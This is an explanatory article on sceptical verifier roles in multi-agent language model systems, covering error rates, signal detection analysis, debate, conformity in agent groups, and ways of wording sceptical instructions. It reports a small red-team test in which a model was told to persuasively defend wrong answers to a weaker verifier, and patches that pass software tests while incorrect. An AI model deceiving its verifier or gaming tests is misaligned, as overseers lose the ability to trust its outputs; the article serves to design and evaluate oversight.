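# Sceptical verifier roles in multi-agent language model systems and their effect on false confirmations

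## Confirming, refuting and the two ways a verifier can be wrong

A sceptical verifier is a language model that examines another model's work, looks for reasons why that work might be wrong, and then gives a verdict. Developers use such verifiers in multi-agent systems, where several language models, or several copies of one, divide a task between them. The model being checked is the producer, and its output may be an answer, a factual claim or a proposed action. The arrangement is common. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) lists the pairing of a generator with an evaluator among the established designs for agents.

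Suppose customers complain that an online shop sometimes charges them twice. A coding agent searches the code, changes one function and reports that it has fixed the bug. Before the change goes live, a second agent receives the report, the new code and the original complaint, with an instruction to refute the claim. If it presses the payment button twice quickly in a test copy of the shop and finds two charges, it has correctly refuted the report.

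The check can fail in two ways. The verifier may accept a fix that does not work because the new function looks plausible, and customers keep paying twice. Or it may misread a log and reject a fix that does work, and the coding agent then changes working code and may break it. A sceptical instruction is meant to reduce the first kind of error. Its value depends on how many more good fixes the verifier rejects as a result. The natural comparison is with a neutral verifier, which is the same model asked only whether the output is correct.

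### Verdicts and error rates

A verifier can confirm an output, refute it, or return "uncertain", which counts as an abstention.

| Verdict | The output is correct | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Correct confirmation | False confirmation |
| Refute | False refutation | Correct refutation |
| Uncertain | Abstention | Abstention |

The false confirmation rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier confirms. The false refutation rate is the share of correct outputs that it refutes. A false confirmation rate of 30% means that the verifier confirmed 30% of the wrong outputs, not that 30% of its confirmations were false. The share of confirmations that are false also depends on how many of the outputs were wrong.

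The literature has no settled names for these errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, uses "false positive" for a wrong output that the checker accepts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats rejection as the positive response, so its "false alarm" is the opposite error, a correct output that the verifier rejects. The glossary of *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses the plainer terms "false-accept rate" and "false-reject rate".

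### Why designers add scepticism

By default, verifiers built from language models tend to accept the answers they check. Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training method, a model attempts problems, an automatic checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and the model learns from the marks. Researchers in this field have had good reason to count the checker's mistakes, because the model learns from those too.

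Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. They take the figures from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. A rule-based checker, which compares the final answer with an answer key by fixed rules, accepted no wrong answers on the same problems and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Cai and colleagues also used both kinds of verifier to reward a mathematics model of 7 billion parameters. The model averaged 29.6% over six benchmarks with rewards from a language-model judge and 41.1% with rule-based rewards.

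Judges that grade against a rubric also tend to wrongly give credit more often than they wrongly deny it. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge that wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly denied 6.8%. On science criteria, it wrongly credited 19.8% and wrongly denied 4.4%. "Wrongly" here means that a panel of stronger models disagreed. Jain and colleagues likewise describe language-model judges as agreeable.

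A verifier in a multi-agent system seldom has an answer key. The survey reports that for one verifier without a key, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger, which means its false confirmation rate rose from 32% to 83%. This is probably because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to see. The survey also found that verifiers accept some answers for reasons unrelated to their quality. Single symbols or stock openings such as "let's reason step by step", with no solution after them, raised average false positive rates to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. These models all date from 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from the exact rates, but even among these models, size alone did not prevent false confirmations.

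Not every verifier leans towards accepting answers. Gupta and Joshi point to AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model (a model that scores answers for use in training), which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. These figures come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), in which El Mansouri and colleagues set aside about 1,500 school mathematics problems and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers in them. An altered number is probably easier to spot than a natural error in reasoning, so the model may accept natural errors more often than 2.0% of the time. Both rates also depend on the cut-off the researchers used to turn the model's continuous scores into accept or reject decisions. RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model for code in the same study, showed the usual lean, accepting 53% of wrong programs and rejecting 23.3% of correct ones.

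Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it tests and who built it. In bug fixing, for example, verifiers often rely on software tests. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, a determined attacker found a patch known to be incorrect that still passed the tests. Of the tests that language models wrote to close such gaps, 61.9% were defective and rejected the official fix. Scepticism therefore helps when a verifier accepts too much, but can be expected to make a verifier that already rejects too much worse.

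### An invented example

In this invented example, a producer makes 1,000 claims, of which 700 are true and 300 false, so the base rate (the share of outputs that are wrong before any checking) is 30%. The neutral verifier accepts 96% of the true claims and 75% of the false ones, while the sceptical verifier accepts 80% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Neither verifier abstains.

| | Neutral verifier | Sceptical verifier |
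|---|---|---|
| True claims confirmed | 672 | 560 |
| True claims refuted | 28 | 140 |
| False claims confirmed | 225 | 90 |
| False claims refuted | 75 | 210 |
| Share of confirmations that are false | 225 of 897 (25%) | 90 of 650 (14%) |
| Share of refutations that are mistaken | 28 of 103 (27%) | 140 of 350 (40%) |

Someone who sees only the confirmed claims will prefer the sceptical verifier, since one in seven of those claims is false, compared with one in four for the neutral verifier. But the sceptical verifier also refutes more than three times as many claims, and two in five of those are true, which is a problem for anyone who has to deal with them. Overall accuracy barely changes, with 747 correct verdicts from the neutral verifier and 770 from the sceptical one.

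A verifier that refutes every claim never confirms a false one, so a drop in false confirmations does not by itself show whether a sceptical verifier judges better or only refutes more often.

### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, makes this separation. Suppose the verifier has some level of suspicion about each output. Suspicion is higher on average for wrong outputs than for correct ones, but the two groups overlap, and the verifier refutes an output whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in units of their spread. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that a detector with a d' of zero cannot tell the groups apart. The threshold, written c, is measured from the midpoint between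 the two averages.

Let H be the share of false claims that the verifier refutes and F the share of true claims that it refutes. With the standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A share of 0.5 gives 0, smaller shares give negative values, and larger shares give positive values. With c in this form, a lower value means the verifier refutes more readily.

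For the neutral verifier, H is 0.25 and F is 0.04, with z values of −0.674 and −1.751, so d' is about 1.08 and c is about 1.21. For the sceptical verifier, H is 0.70 and F is 0.20, with z values of 0.524 and −0.842, so d' is about 1.37 and c is about 0.16. The sceptical verifier has a much lower criterion and somewhat better discrimination.

If the neutral verifier kept its d' of 1.08 but lowered its threshold for refuting until it also refuted 70% of the false claims, its z(F) would be 0.524 − 1.076 = −0.552, which corresponds to an F of about 29%. It would then refute about 203 true claims, whereas the sceptical verifier refuted 140. The 63 fewer true claims refuted are the benefit of better discrimination in this example, and the rest of the change comes from a greater readiness to refute.

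This comparison also shows that Youden's index, a popular summary that Gupta and Joshi use for checkers, can rise without any gain in discrimination. The index equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and it is 0.21 for the neutral verifier and 0.50 for the sceptical one. Lowering the neutral verifier's threshold would already raise its index to 0.41, so most of the gain would have come without better discrimination.

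The formulas for d' also assume that suspicion varies equally widely among correct and wrong outputs, which may not be true. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends fitting a version of the model that allows the spreads to differ. In the invented example, if suspicion varied about three quarters as much among false claims as among true ones, a change of threshold alone would explain both pairs of rates, and the apparent improvement in d' would vanish. Testing this requires rates at several thresholds rather than one pair for each verifier.

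With that caution, the formulas help interpret the published error rates. The values of d' and c below are calculated from those rates.

| Verifier and material | False confirmation rate | False refutation rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, school mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 2.33 | −0.89 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.65 | 0.40 |

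The verifiers were tested on different materials, so the rows do not rank them, but they do show why the remedy differs from case to case. AceMath-7B-RM separates right from wrong well, but its acceptance threshold is too low for most purposes. With the same discrimination and the threshold at the midpoint, both of its error rates would be about 12%. RM-Mistral-7B would still have error rates of about 37% at the midpoint, so no adjustment of its threshold will make it a good verifier.

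Chen and colleagues found in a controlled test that a verifier's threshold for refuting can shift. Five language models audited restaurant recommendations on 19 tasks. They were told that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims against customer reviews. Some recommendations broke one of the user's criteria, and the auditors could always see the review that showed this. The researchers changed only the assistant's account of how it had checked its own work, from no account to a detailed one. Where the reviews lacked labels naming the restaurant, false refutations rose from 39% to 60% with the detailed account, while the auditors still caught 99% or more of the errors. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70, d' rose from 2.42 to 2.66, and c fell from −0.94 to −1.59.

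So these auditors erred towards rejection, against the general tendency, and anyone looking only at an accuracy score would have concluded that they had become worse at finding errors. The effect varied widely between models. With the most elaborate account, which also included a claim that the criterion at issue had been re-checked, Qwen3-next-80b refuted 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58% with no account, whereas two Claude models moved only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The errors were easy to detect and came from a single domain. Because the auditors caught nearly all of them, the exact value of d' depends on very few missed errors, and the change in c is the firmer result.

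Thresholds seem to move easily under small changes of wording. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested manipulations that ought to affect only a language model's bias towards one response, such as stating a base rate. The threshold (c) shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where no condition was at floor or ceiling, while discrimination (d') shifted reliably in 3 of them. Changing only the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average. The paper concludes that the threshold is a property of the model and prompt together. Swapping a neutral prompt for a sceptical one is therefore likely to change c, and any claim that it also changes d' needs separate evidence.

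The sign of c depends on which response a paper counts as a hit, so readers need to check this before comparing values. The formula above follows Chen and colleagues in counting a refuted false claim as a hit, so a negative c marks a verifier that is quick to refute. Other papers may count an accepted true claim as the hit. The hit rate then becomes 1 minus the old false-alarm rate, and the false-alarm rate becomes 1 minus the old hit rate. This leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so the neutral verifier's c of 1.21 becomes −1.21. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* a hit means acting when one should, and a positive c means reluctance to act.

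### What a verdict is worth

The error rates describe the verifier. A user who holds one confirmed claim wants to know how likely that claim is to be false, and this depends on the base rate too. If p is the base rate, A the false confirmation rate and B the false refutation rate, and the verifier never abstains, then

share of confirmations that are false = pA / [pA + (1 − p)(1 − B)]

share of refutations that are mistaken = (1 − p)B / [(1 − p)B + p(1 − A)]

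Here are the two invented verifiers again, with the same error rates and three different producers.

| Base rate | Neutral: false confirmations | Neutral: mistaken refutations | Sceptical: false confirmations | Sceptical: mistaken refutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 59% | 4% | 72% |
| 30% | 25% | 27% | 14% | 40% |
| 60% | 54% | 10% | 36% | 16% |

The percentages are shares of each verifier's confirmations and refutations. When a careless producer is wrong 60% of the time, the sceptical verifier's refutations are usually right, and the neutral verifier's confirmations are wrong more than half the time. With a careful producer, the neutral verifier's confirmations are usually right, but almost three quarters of the sceptical verifier's refutations are mistaken, so a system that discards every refuted output loses mostly good work.

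Whether scepticism is worthwhile also depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 30%, the sceptical verifier prevents 135 false confirmations per 1,000 claims and adds 112 false refutations, so it is worthwhile if a false confirmation does at least 0.83 times as much harm as a false refutation. At 10%, it prevents 45 and adds 144, which raises the threshold to 3.2. That is still a low threshold for the double-charging bug, where an error reaches every customer and a needless second look takes minutes, but not for suggestions about variable names. Chen and colleagues made the same calculation for their auditors, assuming equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations. The detailed account eliminated a miss rate of only 1.4% but raised the false refutation rate by 21 percentage points, so it broke even only if a missed error did about fifteen times as much harm as a false refutation.

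Test sets often contain equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, since that gives good estimates of both error rates. The share of confirmations that are false on such a set will not carry over to a producer that is right 95% of the time. The error rates carry over better, though not perfectly. As the survey's finding about stronger producers suggests, an improved producer may lower the base rate of errors while raising the false confirmation rate, and finding out which effect is larger requires a new measurement.

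### Abstention

An "uncertain" verdict is often the honest one, but it can make a verifier look safer than it is, because an abstention on a wrong output counts as neither a confirmation nor a refutation.

A third hypothetical verifier receives the same 1,000 claims. Of the 300 false ones, it confirms 60, refutes 60 and abstains on 180. Of the 700 true ones, it confirms 280, refutes 70 and abstains on 350. Its false confirmation rate is 20% and its false refutation rate is 10%, both better than the sceptical verifier's 30% and 20%. But it decided only 470 claims, and it confirmed half of the false claims it decided. Its d' on the decided claims is about 0.84, lower than the neutral verifier's.

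The effect of abstentions depends on how the system handles them. If uncertain outputs pass, 240 of the 300 false claims get through, more than with the neutral verifier. If uncertain outputs are blocked, 420 of the 700 true claims are blocked too. If a person reviews them, that person has 530 claims to read. A fair report therefore gives separate abstention rates for correct and wrong outputs, and counts what gets through under the rule the system actually uses. Replies with no readable verdict need their own count, and Gupta and Joshi include the rate of invalid responses in their recommended reporting protocol. In the bug-fixing system, the rule for such replies is easy to overlook. If the program blocks a change only when it finds the word "refuted", it will accept the fix when the verifier crashes halfway through its check.

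## Choosing between a sceptical verifier, a debate and a red team

A single sceptical verifier is one way to check the coding agent's claim that it has fixed the double-charging bug. Developers also use debates, discussion groups, devil's advocates and red teams. People use these names loosely, but the arrangements differ in who argues for what, who decides and what result they produce.

| Arrangement | Who argues for what | Who decides | What comes out |
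|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical verifier | One agent looks for faults in the claim | The same agent | A verdict on the claim |
| Debate with a judge | One agent defends the claim and another attacks it | A judge on neither side | A verdict on the claim |
| Answer-exchange group | Each agent argues for its own current answer | The group, by agreement or majority | A shared answer |
| Group with a devil's advocate | One agent must oppose the leading answer, and the rest argue for their own | The group, by agreement or majority | A shared answer |
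| Red team | Attackers look for inputs on which the system fails | Nobody | A list of failures |

The sceptical verifier guards against false confirmations, but it works alone, so no other agent is assigned to point it out if the verifier misreads a log.

In a debate, one agent argues that the fix works and another argues that it does not. If the opponent cites a log entry as proof of a second charge, the defender can reply that the entry records a refund. A debate therefore offers some protection against both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the fix, provided the judge can tell a sound reply from one that is merely confident.

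An answer-exchange group has no fixed sides. Three agents each decide whether the fix works, read one another's answers and revise their own until they agree or run out of rounds. Researchers often call this "multi-agent debate" too. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes debates in which a judge uses competing arguments to assess an answer from those in which agents revise their responses to improve a joint answer. The exchange can catch a mistake that only one agent made, but it helps little if all three forgot about customers who pay from two browser tabs.

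A devil's advocate opposes whichever answer the other agents favour. If they think a fix for double charging works, it argues that customers will still pay twice, and if they think the fix fails, it argues that it works. This guards against hasty agreement, whereas a sceptical verifier always looks for faults in the producer's claim.

A red team attacks the payment system directly, trying slow connections, expired cards and repeated clicks, and reports every input that leads to two charges. One such input refutes the coding agent's claim, but a week without one does not confirm it. If testers drew 300 payments at random and found no double charge, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of payments result in a double charge. A red team that finds no fault cannot conclude even that, because it picks its inputs by hunch.

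### What a defender adds

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much a missing defender matters. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions, over 448 sessions of each. The consultancy adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. They assessed claims drawn from a set of 121, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Each judge gave an answer, went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers who could cite sources, and then answered again.

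| Judges' beliefs about COVID-19 | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate outperformed consultancy by ten percentage points overall. The difference of 4.7 points among judges with sceptical beliefs was not statistically significant, so most of the evidence comes from judges with mainstream beliefs. These judges moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15.5% of sessions under either arrangement. They moved from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions. The second adviser in a debate therefore helped them keep right answers but did not help them correct more mistakes.

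An unopposed consultant strongly influenced judges, whether it argued for the truth or a falsehood. When it argued for the truth against a judge who had begun wrong, 74.7% of judges changed to the right answer. When it argued for a falsehood against a judge who had begun right, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. A lone sceptic that reports its objections to another decision-maker is in a loosely similar position. The analogy is loose because these figures pool true and false claims, and because the consultant was attacking the judge's opinion, not a producer's output. The consultant also argued for the wrong answer half the time. An adviser who is wrong only 5% of the time would mislead far fewer people, so debate's advantage would probably shrink with a reliable producer.

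Most multi-agent systems use a model as the judge. In the same study, AI judges without a special persona scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges after debate. The judge's access to information also seems to matter. Qian notes that in 2024 Kenton and colleagues found debate better than direct question answering when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, with mixed results on other tasks. A judge that can check a claim itself, for example by pressing the payment button, probably needs debaters less.

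CARP, the system presented in *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, 2026), divides a claim into parts, plans what to check, retrieves evidence and sets a support team against a refutation team. The agents run on several different language models, because the researchers regard groups built from one model as prone to groupthink. On HOVER and FEVEROUS, two collections of claims for fact-checking, CARP was more accurate than single agents and groups built from one model, especially on claims that needed several steps of reasoning. Removing components showed that both the adversarial structure and the step-by-step retrieval contributed. But accuracy counts wrongly rejected and wrongly confirmed claims together, so the gain could come from the support team preventing the first error, the refutation team preventing the second, or both.

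### Letting the producer answer back

The producer can also defend its own work, as in the prover–verifier deliberation described in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The producer gives an answer with three to five supporting sub-claims. The verifier then accepts the answer, rejects it, or asks about the weakest sub-claim. The producer may reply with more support or change its answer. If the verifier has not decided after a set number of turns, usually 12, the attempt counts as a rejection. The system releases an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the producer never changed it. Everything else can go to a stronger model or a person. In the shop, the verifier might ask what happens when a second click arrives before the first payment is complete, and the coding agent would have to explain or show a test.

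The main experiment used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the producer and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The system released 77% of the answers, and 84.2% of those were correct, compared with 52.2% of the withheld answers. When a new prompt made the verifier challenge each answer at least once before accepting it, the system released 65% of the answers, and 89.9% of those were correct.

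Those percentages imply that the stricter prompt cut wrong answers released from about 24 to 13 and raised correct answers withheld from about 24 to 42. If a withheld answer counts as refuted, d', which measures how well correct answers are separated from wrong ones, rose only from about 0.95 to 1.08. Most of the improvement in released answers therefore came from withholding answers more readily.

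*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) re-analysed runs from this work and counted both kinds of error. It also covered Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions. The values of d' and c below are calculated from its counts, again treating withheld answers as refuted.

| Producer and verifier | Questions | Wrong answers released | Correct answers withheld | d' | c |
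|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 50 of 151 (33%) | 1.48 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 70 of 153 (46%) | 1.81 | −0.80 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 72 of 96 (75%) | −0.21 | −0.57 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 57 of 215 (27%) | 0.96 | 0.15 |

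The exact rates for the pair in the first row are uncertain because they do not match the earlier paper, whose percentages imply that about half of the wrong answers got through. On GPQA Diamond, the re-analysed runs let few wrong answers through but withheld a third to a half of the correct ones, despite the chance to reply.

A producer's defence does not help a verifier that cannot follow it. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have challenged only the claims it partly understood and accepted the rest.

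In a simpler method, Sedoc and colleagues had Sonnet answer each GPQA question eight times and released only unanimous answers. This covered 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of the released answers were correct. Both figures are higher than the stricter dialogue's, but the method took eight calls per question, while the dialogues took about three to six. The two methods caught different mistakes. The eight samples agreed on a wrong answer to 12 questions, and the stricter dialogue withheld an answer on 8 of those. Where both methods released an answer, 96.3% were correct. For hard questions, it therefore makes more sense to combine the dialogue with repeated sampling than to replace one with the other.

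Longer questioning also gives a verifier more chances to make a mistake and reject a true claim. Zhang and colleagues considered a human verifier who executes each check properly about 98% of the time, where a properly executed check lets a false claim pass at most 20% of the time. Two checks are then enough to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 10%. Beyond eleven checks, the calculation no longer guarantees a true claim an 80% chance of acceptance.

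They also ran what amounts to a small red-team exercise against the Haiku verifier. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 such defences (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), though the increase could easily be chance. Both rates are below the 15% of honest mistakes that the same verifier accepted in the re-analysed runs, perhaps because honest mistakes cluster on questions that are hard for the verifier too. The exercise tried only two strategies and a third might work better, so 9% is not a reliable ceiling.

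### Groups that talk themselves into agreement

Agreement within a group is weak evidence that an answer is correct. In experiments by Sedoc and colleagues, three copies of Sonnet exchanged answers and agreed on 95% of the GPQA questions. The agreed answers were correct 85.7% of the time, barely above the 83.3% accuracy for all questions.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, studied why agents converge. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

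Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, so a change of answer during a discussion may not be caused by the discussion. They switched 29.3% of the remaining answers to a peer's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Of these 960 changes, 349 were corrections, 295 were new errors and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. After seeing their peers' reasoning, agents switched another 487 answers that they had kept in both earlier conditions, with slightly more new errors (166) than corrections (146).

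Over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had exchanged reasoning or each had reconsidered alone, but the exchange used 57% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The experiment used identical agents and one round, so a mixed group might gain more. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) explain such ties in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, drawing on earlier theory by Choi and colleagues. If an agent's belief already equals the average belief of its neighbours, hearing from them leaves its expected correctness unchanged. Discussion can help when at least one agent has a better answer and the others respond to it.

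Agents may also give in without losing track of the reasons for their first answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested this with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. The agent first answered alone. Then three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, for example Rome, and the agent answered again. Nobody mentioned Spain, the intermediate step. The researchers looked for it in the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activity into the words the model is poised to produce.

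The "premise reading" below covers only agents that gave in. It is the rate at which the original intermediate step ranked among the lens's top 100 tokens, minus the rate for an unrelated control. The researchers repeated the test with each agent's first answer hidden from it.

| Model | Gave in: first answer visible | Gave in: first answer hidden | Premise reading: visible | Premise reading: hidden |
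|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

An agent could thus say "Rome" while its internal activity still carried "Spain". Ni and Zou warn that this does not show what the agent believes, since the model may be working out the intermediate step again from the question. Pushing agents back towards the original step restored the first answer in some cases in the two Qwen models, but not in Gemma or Llama. In the first round of free discussions, a vote based on the internal readings was no more accurate than the plurality of stated answers in any of the four models. In practice, a count of agents that agree may include some that have only stopped objecting.

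Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can still win over a wrong majority. Let w be the probability that an agent states the majority's answer against its own view, and a the probability that it then adopts that answer privately. Let γ be the net rate at which openly stated dissent corrects views. In a group where almost everyone is wrong, the correct minority loses wa of its members per round and gains (1 − w)γ, so its size is multiplied each round by

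1 − wa + (1 − w)γ

The minority grows only if w, the fraction of the time agents withhold their dissent, is below γ / (γ + a). With a at 0.5 and γ at 0.6, this threshold is about 0.55. The minority at first grows by 27% per round if w is 0.3, and shrinks by 17% if w is 0.7.

In tests with nine language models, each agent held part of the evidence, and the gain from discussion fell as the withholding rate rose above the critical value. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Honesty was not always enough, because models that reason before answering often voiced their dissent but readily adopted the majority's answer in private. In a follow-up with four models, removing withholding altogether helped only gpt-4o-mini.

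### Putting the sceptic inside the group

A sceptic that joins a discussion comes under the same pressure. It may drop a sound objection once three other agents disagree, and the final answers will then look unanimous. Even if it holds firm, it may not persuade the others. Hao and colleagues constructed groups in which they knew which peers were right. With four wrong peers, agents ended up with the right answer 5.6% of the time. Replacing one wrong peer with a correct one raised this only to 14.0%, while replacing two raised it to 61.2%.

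A mistaken objection can also spread. In another test, on cases that Hao and colleagues had selected as likely to go wrong, GPT-4o adopted a single peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no argument and 87.0% of the time when it gave a plausible one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so less often, at 20.0% and 37.2%, but the argument still nearly doubled the rate. A sceptic is instructed to produce plausible arguments against a claim, so its false refutations may be more persuasive than an ordinary agent's mistakes.

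Both risks are reasons to have the sceptic judge from outside the discussion. It can record its verdict and reasons before it sees the other agents' views, and the system can act on that record whatever happens later. If the sceptic must take part in a discussion, the results of Ni and Zou suggest keeping its first verdict visible to it. Three of the four models gave in less often when they could see their earlier answer, but Llama gave in more often, so this needs testing with the model in use.

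Instructing agents to resist the majority is a less certain remedy. Hao and colleagues prompted agents to think independently in the fifth of cases where they were most likely to follow a peer. The prompt made agents less willing to change their minds but no better at telling when they should. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy.

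Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, went further and told agents to look for flaws in their peers' answers and to change their own only on clear evidence of a mistake. They report better accuracy on eight benchmarks for the whole system, which also scores answers across all rounds instead of counting final votes. They warn that such agents can become stubborn and less accurate on fairly simple tasks.

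### Does a devil's advocate work for models?

Human groups have long assigned one member to dissent. In 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned critics with sincere ones. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people assigned to dissent can struggle to argue for points they do not believe, and their counterarguments may be superficial or unpersuasive. The same paper describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model acting as devil's advocate improved human teams' decisions under certain conditions.

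It is unclear whether the human difficulty carries over to models. A language model can argue fluently for almost any position, so a lack of conviction may not show in its prose. But telling a model to disagree may change what it says with little effect on what it concludes. Qian had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions, with an instruction at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet at the end of a discussion, members still held their initial option in more than 92% of comparisons. Because opinion questions have no right answers, the experiment cannot show whether hostile turns would have corrected any errors.

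A side test by Ni and Zou hints at a different weakness. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer whatever they believed, the lens showed little trace of the original intermediate step, with readings of 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.04 or less for the other three models. An agent that receives its conclusion in advance may not work out the problem. If so, a model that must argue against the fix could overlook a flaw that an open-minded check would have found. As the researchers point out, a low reading is weak evidence of this. A direct test would give the same questions to an assigned dissenter and to a model that had reached the opposing answer on its own, then count the errors each corrected and the correct answers each overturned.

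Even a persuasive devil's advocate can do net harm, as a calculation with the rules of Mansuri and colleagues shows. Suppose every other agent starts with the same answer and reads three peers, one of which always opposes that answer. Each agent reconsiders with a probability equal to the share of dissent it sees, here one third, and those that reconsider reach the right answer 80% of the time. If the group began wrong, about 27% of the agents become right in the first round. If it began right, about 7% become wrong. When groups begin wrong on 10% of claims, dissent therefore corrects an average of 2.7% of agents and misleads 6.0%. The two effects balance when groups begin wrong on 20% of claims. Constant dissent suits error-prone groups better than careful ones, for the same reason that a sceptical verifier suits an error-prone producer.

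One response is to challenge answers selectively. Yoa and colleagues designed a system in which a lead agent answers alone, and an adversarial check follows only if the probabilities the model assigned to its own words suggest uncertainty. They report costs of about 1.3 times those of a single agent. The weakness is that confident mistakes go unchallenged.

### When each arrangement suits

The table adds the version of the sceptical verifier that lets the producer reply, since it has its own costs.

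| Arrangement | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical verifier | A specific claim that one agent can test, where a false confirmation costs much more than a second look | It refutes correct claims that nobody defends |
| Sceptical verifier with replies from the producer | Claims that rest on steps the verifier can follow, where a person or stronger model can take the withheld ones | It withholds many correct answers, and its verdicts mean little on questions beyond its knowledge |
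| Debate with a judge | Disputed claims with evidence on both sides, especially evidence the judge cannot examine alone | The judge follows the more persuasive side |
| Answer-exchange group | Problems where different agents hold different evidence and say what they hold | Agents agree on a shared mistake, at a higher cost than a simple vote |
| Group with a devil's advocate | Groups that often settle on a wrong answer too quickly | Dissent overturns correct answers or changes only the tone |
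| Red team | A whole system before release, or the verifier itself | Someone reads a lack of findings as proof of safety |

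## Writing the sceptical instruction

An instruction can make a verifier more sceptical in at least six ways. Here is one example of each for the coding agent's claim that customers of the online shop no longer pay twice.

| What the instruction changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Tone | "Review this fix critically and do not go easy on it." |
| Presumption of error | "This fix still contains a mistake. Find it." |
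| Duty to refute | "Try to make the test shop charge one order twice, and report each attempt." |
| Burden of proof | "Reject the fix unless you have seen two quick clicks produce a single charge." |
| Faults fixed before checking | "Before running anything, list up to five ways the fix could fail. Then settle each one with a test." |
| Stated costs | "Passing a broken fix does nine times as much harm as rejecting a working one." |

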